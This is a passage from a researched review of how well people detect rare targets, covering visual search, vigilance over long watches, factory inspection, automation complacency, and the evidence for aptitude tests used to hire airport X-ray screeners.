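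### What the eye tracker added

Peltier and Becker (2020) later published the second study in Peltier's dissertation as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance and sources of errors*. In it, 134 students looked for two guns, a crossbow and a bomb among pictures of everyday objects such as shoes and headphones. Each display held 16 objects, and an eye tracker followed 69 of the students. The students found 82% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 68% at 10%.

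The best combination of tests accounted for 53% of the variation in accuracy at 10% prevalence. Performance in searching for the same weapons at 50% prevalence was again by far the strongest predictor. Working memory again improved the prediction, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns made a small contribution, and introversion was borderline significant. Vigilance and attentional control did not reliably improve the prediction. Peltier concluded that the earlier result for attentional control was probably a false positive, but thought vigilance might still matter in harder or longer searches.

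Eye tracking showed that students who did well at 50% prevalence were less likely to fail to look at a weapon, and less likely to look at one without recognising it. In the dissertation, students with good working memory made fewer errors of both types, although the published abstract links working memory only to recognition. Students who looked at objects more than once also made fewer identification errors, with a correlation of −0.40. Of the tests, only the letter search at 50% prevalence helped predict how many objects a student would look at before giving up, and it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

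Peltier also occasionally asked the students whether their minds had wandered, and their answers did not predict accuracy. This seems to conflict with the newer findings of Dewis and colleagues, whose participants each answered about 355 of these questions. But Peltier's students each answered only about a dozen, which may be too few to rank people reliably.

An employer would want to know whether someone who searches well in one task will also search well in another. The students in the second study also did the old letter search, and those who were good at it tended to be somewhat better at finding weapons. But once the model included the search for weapons at 50% prevalence, the letter search improved the prediction only slightly. Clarke, Irons and colleagues (2020) found even less transfer in *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks*. The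 64 people they tested performed consistently when they repeated a search task, but performance in one of the three tasks did not predict performance in the others. According to Nowakowska and colleagues, other psychological tests have not explained differences in search very well either. This is a further reason to test applicants on something close to the job.

### Ability or patience

In the 2017 letter study, accuracy correlated even more strongly with search time than with any of the tests. How long students searched before correctly answering "absent" correlated 0.79 with their accuracy at 10% prevalence, accounting for 62% of the variation. The more accurate students may have had an ability the others lacked, or they may just have been more willing to keep searching for course credit.

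Several findings suggest that patience helps people find rare targets. Kunar and colleagues had people sign a pledge to do their best, which reduced the low-prevalence effect in a letter search. The pledge made no difference when people searched mammograms, but stressing the medical importance of the task did. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found a smaller effect in older adults. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to a higher quitting threshold. Sharper perception is an unlikely explanation, since eyesight and mental speed tend to decline with age. Peltier also suspected that the harder of the two searches in the second study partly measured "effort or patience".

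Patience cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the speeding tickets gave people more time and they found no more targets. Extra time helps only those who use it to search, and the eye tracker showed that the better students did, by going back to objects they had already looked at. Difficulty telling targets from distractors could also cause impatience, since a student who can barely tell a T from an offset L gains little from looking longer and has good reason to give up.

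Whether the students differed mainly in patience or in ability affects how useful a selection test would be. Applicants who want a job will probably all be patient during a test, even if some would hurry through an ordinary shift. If the students differed mainly in patience, a test that separated them well might not separate applicants, and supervision and incentives might do more good than selection. If they differed mainly in ability, the test should work about as well for applicants. An experiment could help settle this by paying students well for each rare target they found and checking whether the same students still did best. The same uncertainty arises when reviewers who spend longer on AI-written code find more of its faults.

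### Airport officers and players of a search game

Professional searchers, who have more reason than students to take their time, also differ in how long they look. Biggs, Clark and Mitroff (2017), in *Who should be searching?*, had officers of the US Transportation Security Administration search for a T among Ls. Half of the displays contained a T, so targets were not rare. On average the officers missed 29 of the 128 Ts, but the best missed only 2 and the worst 69. The average time to answer "absent" rose from 5.5 seconds for 8 letters to 15.5 seconds for 32, and officers whose times rose more steeply missed fewer Ts.

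An earlier comparison of officers with people who did not search for a living suggested that what predicts accuracy changes with experience. Among the non-professionals and the newest officers, those who searched longer were more accurate. Among the most experienced officers, the best predictor of accuracy was consistency, meaning that an officer spent about the same time on each display of a given size.

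The 2017 results only partly support this. Among 40 officers with no more than three years of experience, the time measure was the strongest predictor of misses and consistency had no effect. Among 54 officers with at least six years, the time measure predicted misses just as strongly, but consistency also helped. Officers may become more consistent with practice, or the inconsistent ones may leave. The study compared different officers, each at one point in their career, so it cannot show which is true. If consistency comes with practice, a test of newcomers might not reveal who will develop it.

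The officers also filled in a personality questionnaire. Conscientious officers missed fewer Ts, which agrees with Jennifer Murphy's advice to commanders looking for bomb-finders, but the correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. Introverts did no better than extraverts. Among Peltier and Becker's students, introverts did slightly better, but conscientious people had no advantage. Personality therefore looks like a weak guide to search skill. Both studies also measured how well people found letters, so they don't show whether any test predicts how well screeners find weapons in luggage.

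The largest set of search data comes from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players look for prohibited items in luggage. *What can 1 billion trials tell us about visual search?* (Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues, 2015) proposed using the game's data to answer questions that laboratory studies can't. *Comparing apples to oranges to bananas* (Siqi-Liu, Siritzky and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 3.8 billion searches by 15.5 million people. It compared the effects of what was in the bag, what the player had seen in earlier searches, and how good the player was. These correspond to improving detection at work through better displays, training and selection. All three factors strongly affected performance, and differences between players had a larger effect than the other two.

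This is the broadest evidence that some people are much better searchers than others, and it supports selection. But the conference abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how far individual differences outweighed practice. Siqi-Liu and colleagues judged players' ability partly by their hit rates in the game itself, so the result shows that people who find many targets in the game tend to keep finding them. It does not show that a test given beforehand could have identified those people. Players are also more varied than job applicants, since anyone with a phone can play, including people barely paying attention. Individual differences would probably matter less among applicants who were all trying hard.

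## Who stays alert over long watches and on inspection lines

Each search in the laboratory studies lasted seconds, but radar operators, sentries and factory inspectors have to keep looking for hours. During the Second World War, British airborne observers watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They missed more of the blips as a flight went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He measured the decline, which psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

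### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had people watch a black pointer move 0.3 inches every second around a blank clock face. They had to press a key when it jumped 0.6 inches instead. Anyone alerted to the double jump could see it clearly, but Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that it came only 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found much the same pattern. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15.

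A half-hour break restored performance fully. Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message during the two hours. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a message urged them to try harder. Another group learned that more signals would come once an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, and this made no difference. The message may therefore have helped mainly by interrupting the watch.

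Evidence from real jobs is less uniform. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) added simulated aircraft to the live display on which military operators identified planes entering Canadian airspace. Detection fell with time on watch only on the midnight shift. In a study of 30 ship's officers in a realistic simulator, reactions were slower and lapses more common at the end of every four-hour watch. Another study gave 42 closed-circuit television operators 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23% of them lost concentration in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Employers can address this without choosing different people. Breaks are one option, and See describes experiments in which 200 mg of caffeine kept soldiers on three-hour simulated sentry duty from becoming slower to detect targets.

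### Why detection falls

People may simply become less willing to report a target. They often start a session expecting more targets than there are, and when few appear, they demand more evidence before reporting one. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a target. People's criterion for reporting a target became stricter as the session went on, particularly when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not fall. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found that people at first reported more targets than there were, and that their reports then fell towards the true number.

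According to resource theory, which See considers the best supported explanation, attention draws on a limited supply that a demanding watch uses up faster than the person can restore it. Sensitivity should then fall, most of all when the work is fast and burdens memory. Parasuraman tested this in 1979 by having people listen for a slightly louder tone among ordinary ones, so they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. When people listened instead for a tone inside a burst of noise, with no standard to remember, sensitivity did not fall at either speed.

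A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that such losses are more common than this. They compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of a watch across 138 experimental conditions. The average drop was 0.73 and the median 0.55, in units of the random variation in people's scores. People also rate long watches as hard work, which fits resource theory better than the older idea that the job is too dull to keep people alert. The theory's weak point is that researchers still disagree about what the resource is in the brain, although changes in blood flow are a candidate.

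Dull work can also cause minds to wander. Suppose an inspector has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% while watching, but stops watching for a fifth of the time. The overall rates fall to 64% and 4%, which lowers the calculated d' from 2.49 to 2.11 and raises c from 0.40 to 0.70. The lapses make the inspector appear less sensitive and more cautious, although neither is true of the time spent watching.

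Newer experiments have tried to separate these causes. Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity are really changes in criterion. When false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter criterion can lower only the hit rate, which reduces d'. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in names of other creatures to provoke more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to targets and these lures, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature.

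McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals to help identify lapses of attention, since someone whose mind is elsewhere will miss even an obvious target. They found evidence of all three changes: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when another team applied the method to a large existing dataset, they found evidence of lapses and none of lower sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

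Training may help as well as selection. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could detect the targets almost automatically. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Performance declined only in tasks that still took deliberate effort.

### Personality and intelligence

People differ greatly in how well they keep watch, and See reports that the same person tends to perform consistently over time. But it has been hard to predict who will do well. Age and sex are poor guides. Of 11 studies that compared men and women, six found no difference, two found that men did better, and three found differences only when sex was combined with other factors.

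Extraversion is the trait that psychologists have studied most. Hans Eysenck proposed that introverts have a higher resting level of arousal, which should help them tolerate monotony. Koelega reviewed the evidence in 1992 under the heading "30 years of inconsistencies", and later researchers disagree about what the review found. Peltier and Becker describe it as a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which introverts consistently had higher hit rates and declined less over time. See cites it for the view that introverts perform better overall but are no better at sustaining their performance. Smulders and Meijer (2008), in *Extraversion and performance*, describe its support for Eysenck as mild and mention many null results.

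Smulders and Meijer compared 22 of the most introverted and 21 of the most extraverted students from a pool of 370. Each student spent 27 minutes pressing a button to show which way an arrow pointed. The groups did not differ reliably in average speed or accuracy, but the extraverts' slowest responses to blurred arrows got slower as the task went on, which could matter to a driver or a pilot. However, comparing the two extremes makes a trait look more important than it would be among ordinary applicants.

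Schmidt, Beauducel and colleagues (2004) note in *Vigilance performance and extraversion reconsidered* that an earlier experiment found no difference between introverts and extraverts, even though it followed Koelega's conclusions about when one should appear. They then searched past studies for a task that would produce a difference. This is reasonable for testing Eysenck's theory, but an employer cannot choose a job's tasks to make the difference appear.

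Other traits look promising in See's review. People do better if they are conscientious, seldom bored, seldom absent-minded, or convinced that they control their own lives. People who can easily pick a detail out of a larger pattern also do better, and this ability is close to the one that the Hidden Figures test measured in Bucklin's jungle study. But See considers screening methods to be at an early stage.

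Opinion has shifted on whether intelligence predicts how well people perform on long watches. McGrath concluded in 1963 that selecting people for watches by general intelligence was not worth pursuing, and according to See, a 2011 review by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that intelligence and performance were essentially unrelated. In *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (2017), Matthews, Warm and Smith think that ability matters more than researchers believed in the 1980s. The kind of watch may explain part of the disagreement, since only some watches require people to remember what a normal item looks like.

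### A short watch as a selection test

In *Vigilant Warrior™*, Weldon and Shingledecker (2009) tried to combine several kinds of test into a commercial battery for choosing soldiers. The US Army Research Institute funded the work. The main test was a 12-minute watch in which pairs of letters flashed up quickly against a distracting background. People looked either for any matching pair or for one particular pair, "OO", which they had to keep in mind. Detection fell over the 12 minutes much as it does in a long watch.

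In a pilot study, 210 students took the short watch together with tests of personality, ability and mood. Half of them did each version.

| Correlation with targets found | Any matching pair | Only "OO" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with sets of letters | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Vocabulary | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Impulsivity | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Distractibility and daydreaming | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Engagement before the task | 0.36 | 0.12 |
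| Engagement after the task | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Engagement here means feeling energetic, motivated and able to concentrate. The figures from after the task are hard to interpret, because noticing that they are doing well may make people feel more engaged. None of the personality correlations was statistically significant. *Individual differences in vigilance* (Shaw, Matthews and colleagues, 2010), which appears to cover the same students, also found personality a weak predictor, though extraverts did somewhat worse.

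Weldon and Shingledecker then gave 462 people a 45-minute version of the battery, followed by a 60-minute watch. Participants monitored a map of moving military vehicles, led by a tank with two gun barrels that appeared for a twentieth of a second at a time. Some had to report when the barrels differed in length. Others had to remember the normal length and report when both barrels were longer. The table shows how much of the variation between people each set of tests explained as the researchers added the sets one after another.

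| Share of variation in sensitivity | Barrels differ | Both barrels longer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and vocabulary | 9% | 15% |
| Added by the 12-minute watch | 20% | 12% |
| Added by engagement | 4% | 1% |
| Total | 33% | 28% |

Personality was unrelated to performance. The short watch probably predicts more than the table shows, because the ability tests were entered first and any predictive power the two shared was counted as theirs. *Predicting Battlefield Vigilance* (2014), apparently based on the same 462 people, reports a total of 24% to 44% for the battery, depending on the version of the watch, and under 10% for standard psychological tests.

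The difference would matter to an employer. Explaining a total of 33% of the variance in performance corresponds to a correlation of 0.57. If an employer used a test with that correlation to hire the top fifth of applicants, those hired would perform on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the applicant mean. With a correlation of 0.17, the strongest found for impulsivity in the pilot study, the gain would be about 0.24 standard deviations.

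The short watch did better than the personality scales partly because it required some of the same skills as the long one. Other results support this. In the study by Matthews and colleagues, 220 students completed two 12-minute watches in which they looked for lines that were too long. Hit rates on the two correlated 0.59, whereas engagement correlated only about 0.2 with either. Parasuraman and Davies found in 1977 that performance on two watches correlated more strongly if both relied on memory, or neither did. Performance on watches that involve listening tends to correlate weakly with performance on those that involve looking. A test therefore has to resemble the watch people are being chosen for, and a general test of alertness may not be much use.

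Another possible reason is that people took the short watch just before the long one, so anyone who had slept badly was likely to do worse on both. In a second experiment, Matthews and colleagues tested 204 people on two days several months apart, and 96 of them had a cold on the second day. The cold lowered both engagement and detection, and the loss of engagement could account statistically for the whole effect on detection. A short watch may therefore partly measure the person's condition that day. That would make it useful for deciding who is fit to start a shift, but less useful for deciding whom to employ for years. Giving the short watch a month before the long one would show how well it still predicts performance.

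The 33% is probably too high. Weldon and Shingledecker picked the strongest measure of mood after seeing how each one correlated with the result, which tends to inflate the final figure, and they did not report testing it on a new group. The long watch was a simulation. More fundamentally, they predicted people's average performance over the hour, not how much it declined. Employers have good reason to care about the average, since someone who falls from 90% to 75% still finds more than someone who stays at 60%, but it doesn't show whose performance declines least. Matthews and colleagues report that engaged people declined less in two studies, while a third found that engagement was more closely related to overall performance than to the decline.

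### Factory inspection

Factory inspectors were catching faults in the output of machines long before anyone used computers to make decisions. They keep watch over a steady stream of items with few faults. A 1986 review by Drury and Wang found that laboratory results on defect frequency, defect type and product complexity carry over well to industry. A missed fault can have serious consequences. In 1988 the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 failed in flight after inspectors had overlooked damage in several places.

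Inspectors can miss more faults during a shift without becoming any worse at recognising them. Craig and Colquhoun found that detection declined substantially within sessions of an inspection task, and they attributed this to people adjusting how many parts they rejected to match how many faults they had come to expect. For example, an inspector with a d' of 2.5 might check 1,000 parts, 20 of them faulty. If the inspector expects about 60 faults and rejects that many parts, they would catch about 16 of the 20. If they learn that faults are rarer and reject only 20 parts, they would catch about 11. The hit rate falls from 79% to 56% with no change in sensitivity.

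Swets's 1977 review covered about 30 recent studies that applied signal detection theory to watches, roughly half of them industrial. The most consistent finding was that people adopted a stricter criterion over time, meaning they required more evidence before reporting a signal. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from noise, often did not fall, and where it did, the loss was around 20%. A factory that ranks its inspectors only by missed faults may therefore be ranking them by what they expect to find, so it needs to count false alarms too.

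Training also changes expectations. In several experiments, people who first practised with frequent targets later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, whether targets in the later test were frequent or rare. This practice resembles the short runs of frequent targets that Wolfe's team used to counter the low-prevalence effect, and it may also increase false alarms, as those runs did. See's review also covers simpler ways to increase detection, which are giving people feedback during the watch, rewarding them in a way that favours reporting doubtful items, and having them work in pairs.

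Past results give little reason to prefer aptitude tests. McGrath tried several that seem well suited to an inspector, including proofreading and visual speed and accuracy, and none reliably predicted performance on a watch. The results with the 12-minute watch suggest testing applicants on a short run of the factory's own parts, including a known number of faulty ones. Such a test is easier to set up for an inspection line than for most detection jobs, because the factory can save and reuse faulty parts.

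### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation has turned many operators into supervisors who step in only when something goes wrong. See's list of vigilance failures includes a 2009 Northwest Airlines flight whose pilots flew 150 miles past their destination despite numerous warnings. It also includes the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines flight in San Francisco, in which none of the four pilots on board noticed that the plane was flying too slowly until seven seconds before impact.

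Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system handled engine faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. They caught fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught failures well in either case. Limited alertness therefore doesn't fully explain the poor monitoring, which appeared only when other work competed for their attention.

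This makes it risky to choose supervisors with a test that involves only watching. Weldon and Shingledecker included two versions of the tank watch that come closer to supervision. In one, people also answered spoken questions about where vehicles were, and in the other they received imperfect hints that a target might be coming. The battery predicted performance to some extent in every version. But people given hints still had to detect the targets themselves, so the experiment cannot show who would notice if a trusted system failed.

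Working memory could plausibly help people who monitor a machine while doing something else, but the evidence from ordinary watches is mixed. According to See, impaired working memory lowers performance when people must compare each item with a remembered standard. Yet an earlier experiment by Matthews and colleagues found no significant link between performance on that kind of watch and scores on a test of verbal working memory. Neither result involved automation that made mistakes.

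Unreliable automation causes a different problem, known as alarm fatigue. Where real emergencies are rare, most alarms are false, as at the airport, and staff learn to ignore them. In 2010 a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston died after staff had tuned out alarms for 20 minutes. A good supervisor has to resist both alarm fatigue and complacency, and the same person may not be good at both. Planted faults could test for each on the job, like the simulated aircraft in the Canadian airspace study, which looked exactly like real ones.

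## Hiring airport X-ray screeners by test

Many European airports already hire X-ray screeners partly by testing how well they see (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019, *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*). The best documented of these tests is the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which psychologists at the University of Zurich developed in the early 2000s. They later compared screeners who had passed it with colleagues hired before their airport used it.

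### What makes an X-ray image hard

A screener usually has about four to six seconds for each bag. The scanner colours the image by material: orange for organic materials, which include most explosives but also food and clothing; blue for metal; and green for anything in between. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, point out that the machine averages the materials wherever two objects overlap. An explosive lying across metal can therefore appear green, the colour screeners have least reason to worry about. Luggage also has no standard layout, so a screener can't learn where to look the way a radiologist can with a chest X-ray.

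*Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement* (Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer, 2005) describes two sources of difficulty in X-ray screening. The first is the image. A weapon is harder to find in a crowded bag (bag complexity), underneath other objects (superposition), or turned to an unusual angle (viewpoint). The second is the screener's knowledge. A switchblade can look like a pen on an X-ray, and most people have never seen a homemade bomb. Schwaninger and colleagues argue that training supplies the knowledge, but that coping with a difficult image depends mostly on ability. If they are right, airports should select screeners for that ability and teach them what threats look like on an X-ray.

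The X-Ray Object Recognition Test is designed to measure the ability alone. It uses only guns and knives, because everyone knows what those look like, and applicants see all 16 weapons for ten seconds before the test begins. The images are grey because colour would mainly help people who already know what the colours mean. Each weapon appears from an easy and a difficult angle, in emptier and fuller bags, and with little or much lying on top of it. This gives 128 images with a weapon, and the same bags also appear without one, for 256 in total. Applicants see each image for four seconds and then click "OK" or "NOT OK".

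The psychologists paired it with a second test, the Prohibited Items Test, which measures knowledge. It includes explosives, chemicals, gas sprays and ivory, and shows each item from an easy angle for up to ten seconds. Someone who misses an item under those conditions probably doesn't know what it looks like.

Schwaninger and colleagues gave both tests to 134 screeners with at least two years' experience and to 134 young men with none. They scored both groups with A', which combines hits and false alarms and runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The screeners scored 16% higher than the novices on the knowledge test but only 6% higher on the ability test. Crowded bags, overlapping objects and odd angles hindered the screeners nearly as much as the novices.

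This supports the division between ability and knowledge, but the 6% probably understates what screeners learn. A' compresses differences near the top of its scale. Someone who finds 80% of weapons with 20% false alarms has an A' of 0.88. Someone who finds 90% with 10% false alarms makes half as many errors of both kinds, yet scores only 8% higher. The screeners also averaged 41 years old and the novices 23, and visual abilities of this sort tend to decline with age. The two tests don't measure separate things, since scores on them correlated 0.51 among the screeners and 0.42 among the novices.

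### What trained screeners do better than students

Hättenschwiler and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people can learn much of this supposedly fixed ability. They gave students and professional screeners a close copy of the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, a hard visual search task (finding a T among Ls), and a set of ability tests, mostly from intelligence batteries.

| | 128 students | 112 professional screeners |
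|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in the letter search (d') | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity in the X-ray test (d_a) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Correlation between the two searches | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| *Correlation of the X-ray score with:* | | |
| Remembering designs and finding hidden shapes | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rotating, unfolding and slicing solid shapes | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speed at spotting small differences | 0.22 | 0.11 (not significant) |

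The two groups were equally good at finding letters, but the professionals were far better at finding guns and knives. Selection may explain part of their lead, because they had all passed a test of this kind to get the job, but it cannot explain most of it. The professionals' average X-ray score was more than three standard deviations above the students' (the students' standard deviation was 0.3). If applicants resemble the students, an airport that gave no training would have to hire only about the best one in 1,000 to get such a group, even with a perfect test. Hättenschwiler and colleagues also think training and experience are the more likely cause. They found no reliable benefit from additional years in the job, but all the professionals had already worked for more than two years, and most of the learning seems to happen early.

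Even so, the trained professionals still differed in ability. People who scored higher on tests of remembering designs and finding hidden shapes also did better on the X-ray test, and the correlation was as strong among the professionals as among the students. One of these tests resembles the Hidden Figures Test, which predicted who found devices in the Panamanian jungle. Training therefore appears to improve everyone's performance but preserve many of the differences between people, which would make both selection and training worthwhile.

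The letter search would be a poor substitute for an X-ray test. Scores on the two tests correlate at only about 0.35, or about 0.45 after correcting for the imperfect reliability of both. An airport that hired people on their letter-search scores would get some good screeners but reject many others.

### Scoring screeners at work

Airports can measure screeners' detection on the job with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying that the threat was fictional. Because the software plants these threats, the airport knows how many each screener missed. But the test covers only the threats in the software's library, and a screener who has seen the same pictures many times may recognise them. In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (2006), Hardmeier,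 Hofer and Schwaninger advise using a large library of realistic images and combining several months of results.

Among 86 screeners, scores on the X-Ray Object Recognition Test correlated 0.41 with how well they detected projected threats over 17 months. That is higher than the average of 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues estimate for work-sample tests across all jobs, but with only 86 people, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.22 to 0.57. The Prohibited Items Test had a higher correlation, 0.54, but beginners would lack the knowledge it measures. The two tests correlated 0.61 with each other among 453 screeners.

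The 86 were also working screeners rather than applicants, so their experience may have inflated the correlation. The correlation could instead be too low if the weakest screeners had already left. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test ranks people consistently within a single sitting, with reliabilities mostly above 0.85. Hardmeier and colleagues do not report how consistent scores are when people retake the test weeks later.

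If the correlation of 0.41 held for applicants, an airport that hired the top fifth by test score would get screeners who were, on average, about 0.57 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Among the 122 screeners that Sterchi and colleagues analysed, hit rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the gain would be about 4 points, for example from 70 threats found in 100 to 74. Applicants probably vary more than people already in the job, so the real gain could be larger. It would still be much smaller than the difference that Hättenschwiler and colleagues found between students and professionals.

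### Screeners hired with and without the test

Hardmeier and colleagues compared two groups of employees on the Prohibited Items Test. The airport had selected the first group partly by their results on the X-Ray Object Recognition Test. It had hired the second group under its old procedure.

| | Hired with the test | Hired without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of screeners | 101 | 453 |
| Average age | 35 | 49 |
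| Share who were men | 70% | 31% |
| Experience | about 1 year | 2 to 26 years, average 10 |
| Other hiring steps | colour vision test, English test, interview | colour vision test, spoken English test, interview |

The screeners hired with the test did much better, despite having far less experience. Hardmeier and colleagues' statistics imply a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which would account for about 28% of the variation in scores. After the researchers adjusted for age and experience, the hiring method accounted for about 7% of the remaining variation (an effect size of 0.07).

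Selection could hardly have produced the unadjusted gap of 1.6 standard deviations. If the two tests correlate 0.61 among applicants, as they do among existing screeners, the airport would have had to hire only about the top 1% of applicants to produce a gap that large. But ordinary selection could produce the adjusted gap, so the test may well have helped.

How much hiring by test helped is uncertain because the airport didn't assign people to the two hiring procedures at random. The groups differed by almost 14 years in average age, and their difference in experience is especially hard to adjust for. The newcomers all had about one year of experience and the others all had at least two, so estimating how the others would have scored after one year means extending a trend beyond the data. The groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways. The newcomers had finished their classroom training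 about a year before, while some colleagues had finished theirs decades earlier, possibly with worse materials. The adjustment also left out the difference in sex ratio, but this is less of a worry because Schwaninger and colleagues found no significant difference between male and female screeners on either test.

The outcome measure is another weakness, because the Prohibited Items Test closely resembles the X-Ray Object Recognition Test. Both use still images, half of them containing a weapon or other banned item, and the same two buttons. People who do well on one test are likely to do well on the other, even if the groups differ less at the checkpoint. Hardmeier and colleagues knew this and had begun to compare the groups on projected threats, but had no results when they published.

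The test's developers also have a stake in its success. CASRA, a Zurich organisation, credits its own experts with designing the X-Ray Object Recognition Test in its sales leaflet, *Assessment test for the selection of potential X-ray screeners*. Schwaninger wrote the test's manual, and Zurich Airport paid for both the 2005 and the 2006 studies. According to the leaflet, people selected with the test generally perform 20% better in certification exams. The accompanying chart uses A', so this does not mean they find 20% more threats, and the leaflet does not mention age or experience. This does not make the published figures wrong, and they are detailed enough for outsiders to check, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the test would be more valuable than another study from the same group.

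Scanners have also changed, and some airports now use machines that show each bag from two directions, or computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. Rotating the image should reduce two of the three difficulties that the X-Ray Object Recognition Test was built around, awkward angles and overlapping objects. Donnelly and colleagues doubt that the new machines fundamentally change the task, but an airport that has bought CT scanners can't assume that a correlation found with older machines still applies.

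### Shorter tests and questionnaires

Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, tried a quicker alternative to the X-Ray Object Recognition Test. They adapted the mobile game *Airport Scanner* into a tablet test of 72 simulated bags, in which people tap any prohibited item they see. They gave it to officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. Officers who did well on the test were faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

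This is valuable because the outcome was performance at work. But the abstract reports that the relationship was statistically significant without saying how strong it was. The study also tested serving officers, so it has the same problem with experience as the Zurich correlation. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe disclose in *Predicting airport screening officers visual search competency with a rapid assessment*, a 2017 conference poster on the work, that Mitroff and Sharpe co-own a company that predicts and assesses aviation security performance. The main evidence for a test therefore comes from people with a commercial interest in such tests in both Europe and America.

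Spain and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Predictors of Visual Search Success in Transportation Security Officers*, studied 375 TSA officers. Some screened bags, and others were behaviour detection officers, who watch passengers for suspicious conduct. The best predictors of accuracy in a simulated search were how fast and how consistently the officers searched. Those predictors are of little help in choosing a test, because measuring them already requires a search task. Spatial ability also predicted accuracy among the bag screeners, as did how often they played video games among the behaviour detection officers.

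None of this shows which screeners are better at finding weapons at a checkpoint. RTI, a US research institute, describes its research for the TSA in *Basic and Applied Science to Improve Airport Security Screening*. It lists visual working memory, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness among the traits of better searchers. RTI was also developing tests for selecting behaviour detection officers, and says it still had to check them against performance on the job.

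A questionnaire would be even cheaper. In *Self-Rated Attention to Detail Predicts Threat Detection Performance in Security X-Ray Images*, Rusconi and colleagues (2012) asked 124 untrained people how much they notice details, then had 15 high scorers and 14 low scorers look for threats in X-rays of small vehicles. The high scorers were more sensitive to threats. But comparing only the extremes exaggerates a trait's importance, as in Smulders and Meijer's comparison of introverts and extraverts.

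A larger study by the same team found a much weaker relationship. Rusconi and colleagues (2015), in *XRIndex*, tested 215 untrained people on 60 X-rays of hand luggage. Self-rated attention to detail accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and its relationship with sensitivity was not significant. People who said they noticed patterns and liked numbers did better, while those who said they were good at remembering phone numbers and birthdays did slightly worse. The researchers used these answers to individual questions to build a ten-question scale, the XRIndex, which accounted for 7% to 8%. Those figures are somewhat inflated because the questions were chosen using data from the same 215 people, although the team reports that the scale also predicted performance in a separate sample.

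Rusconi and colleagues' accuracy results imply that someone who scores 5 on the XRIndex would judge 4.4 more bags in every 100 correctly than someone who scores −5. They calculate 8.7 more, but that figure is the expected difference in hit rate minus false-alarm rate. The ten-point gap between the two people is also large for a scale with a standard deviation of 4.

The questionnaire has only ten questions, so even if it predicts performance weakly, it may be useful when an employer needs to hire thousands of people in a few weeks. Rusconi and colleagues give the example of the 2012 London Olympics, when the security firm G4S could not supply enough guards and the authorities had to bring in 10,700 troops and police. But applicants who want the job have a reason to describe themselves as observant. The team made the purpose of the XRIndex harder to guess for this reason, but none of the participants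 in these studies was applying for a job. They were also all novices, so the results don't show whether the questionnaire predicts performance after training.

### Covert tests and real misses

Projected threats test only how well a screener reads an image. Governments test a whole checkpoint by sending investigators through it with fake bombs and weapons. In the best-known result, from 2015, screeners in the United States missed 67 of 70 such items, as Fortune (2015) reported from a leak to ABC News. One investigator set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

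The official report on covert testing that September concerned scanners that look for items under passengers' clothes, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. If the leaked figure came from those tests, it is not evidence of how well screeners read X-rays of bags.

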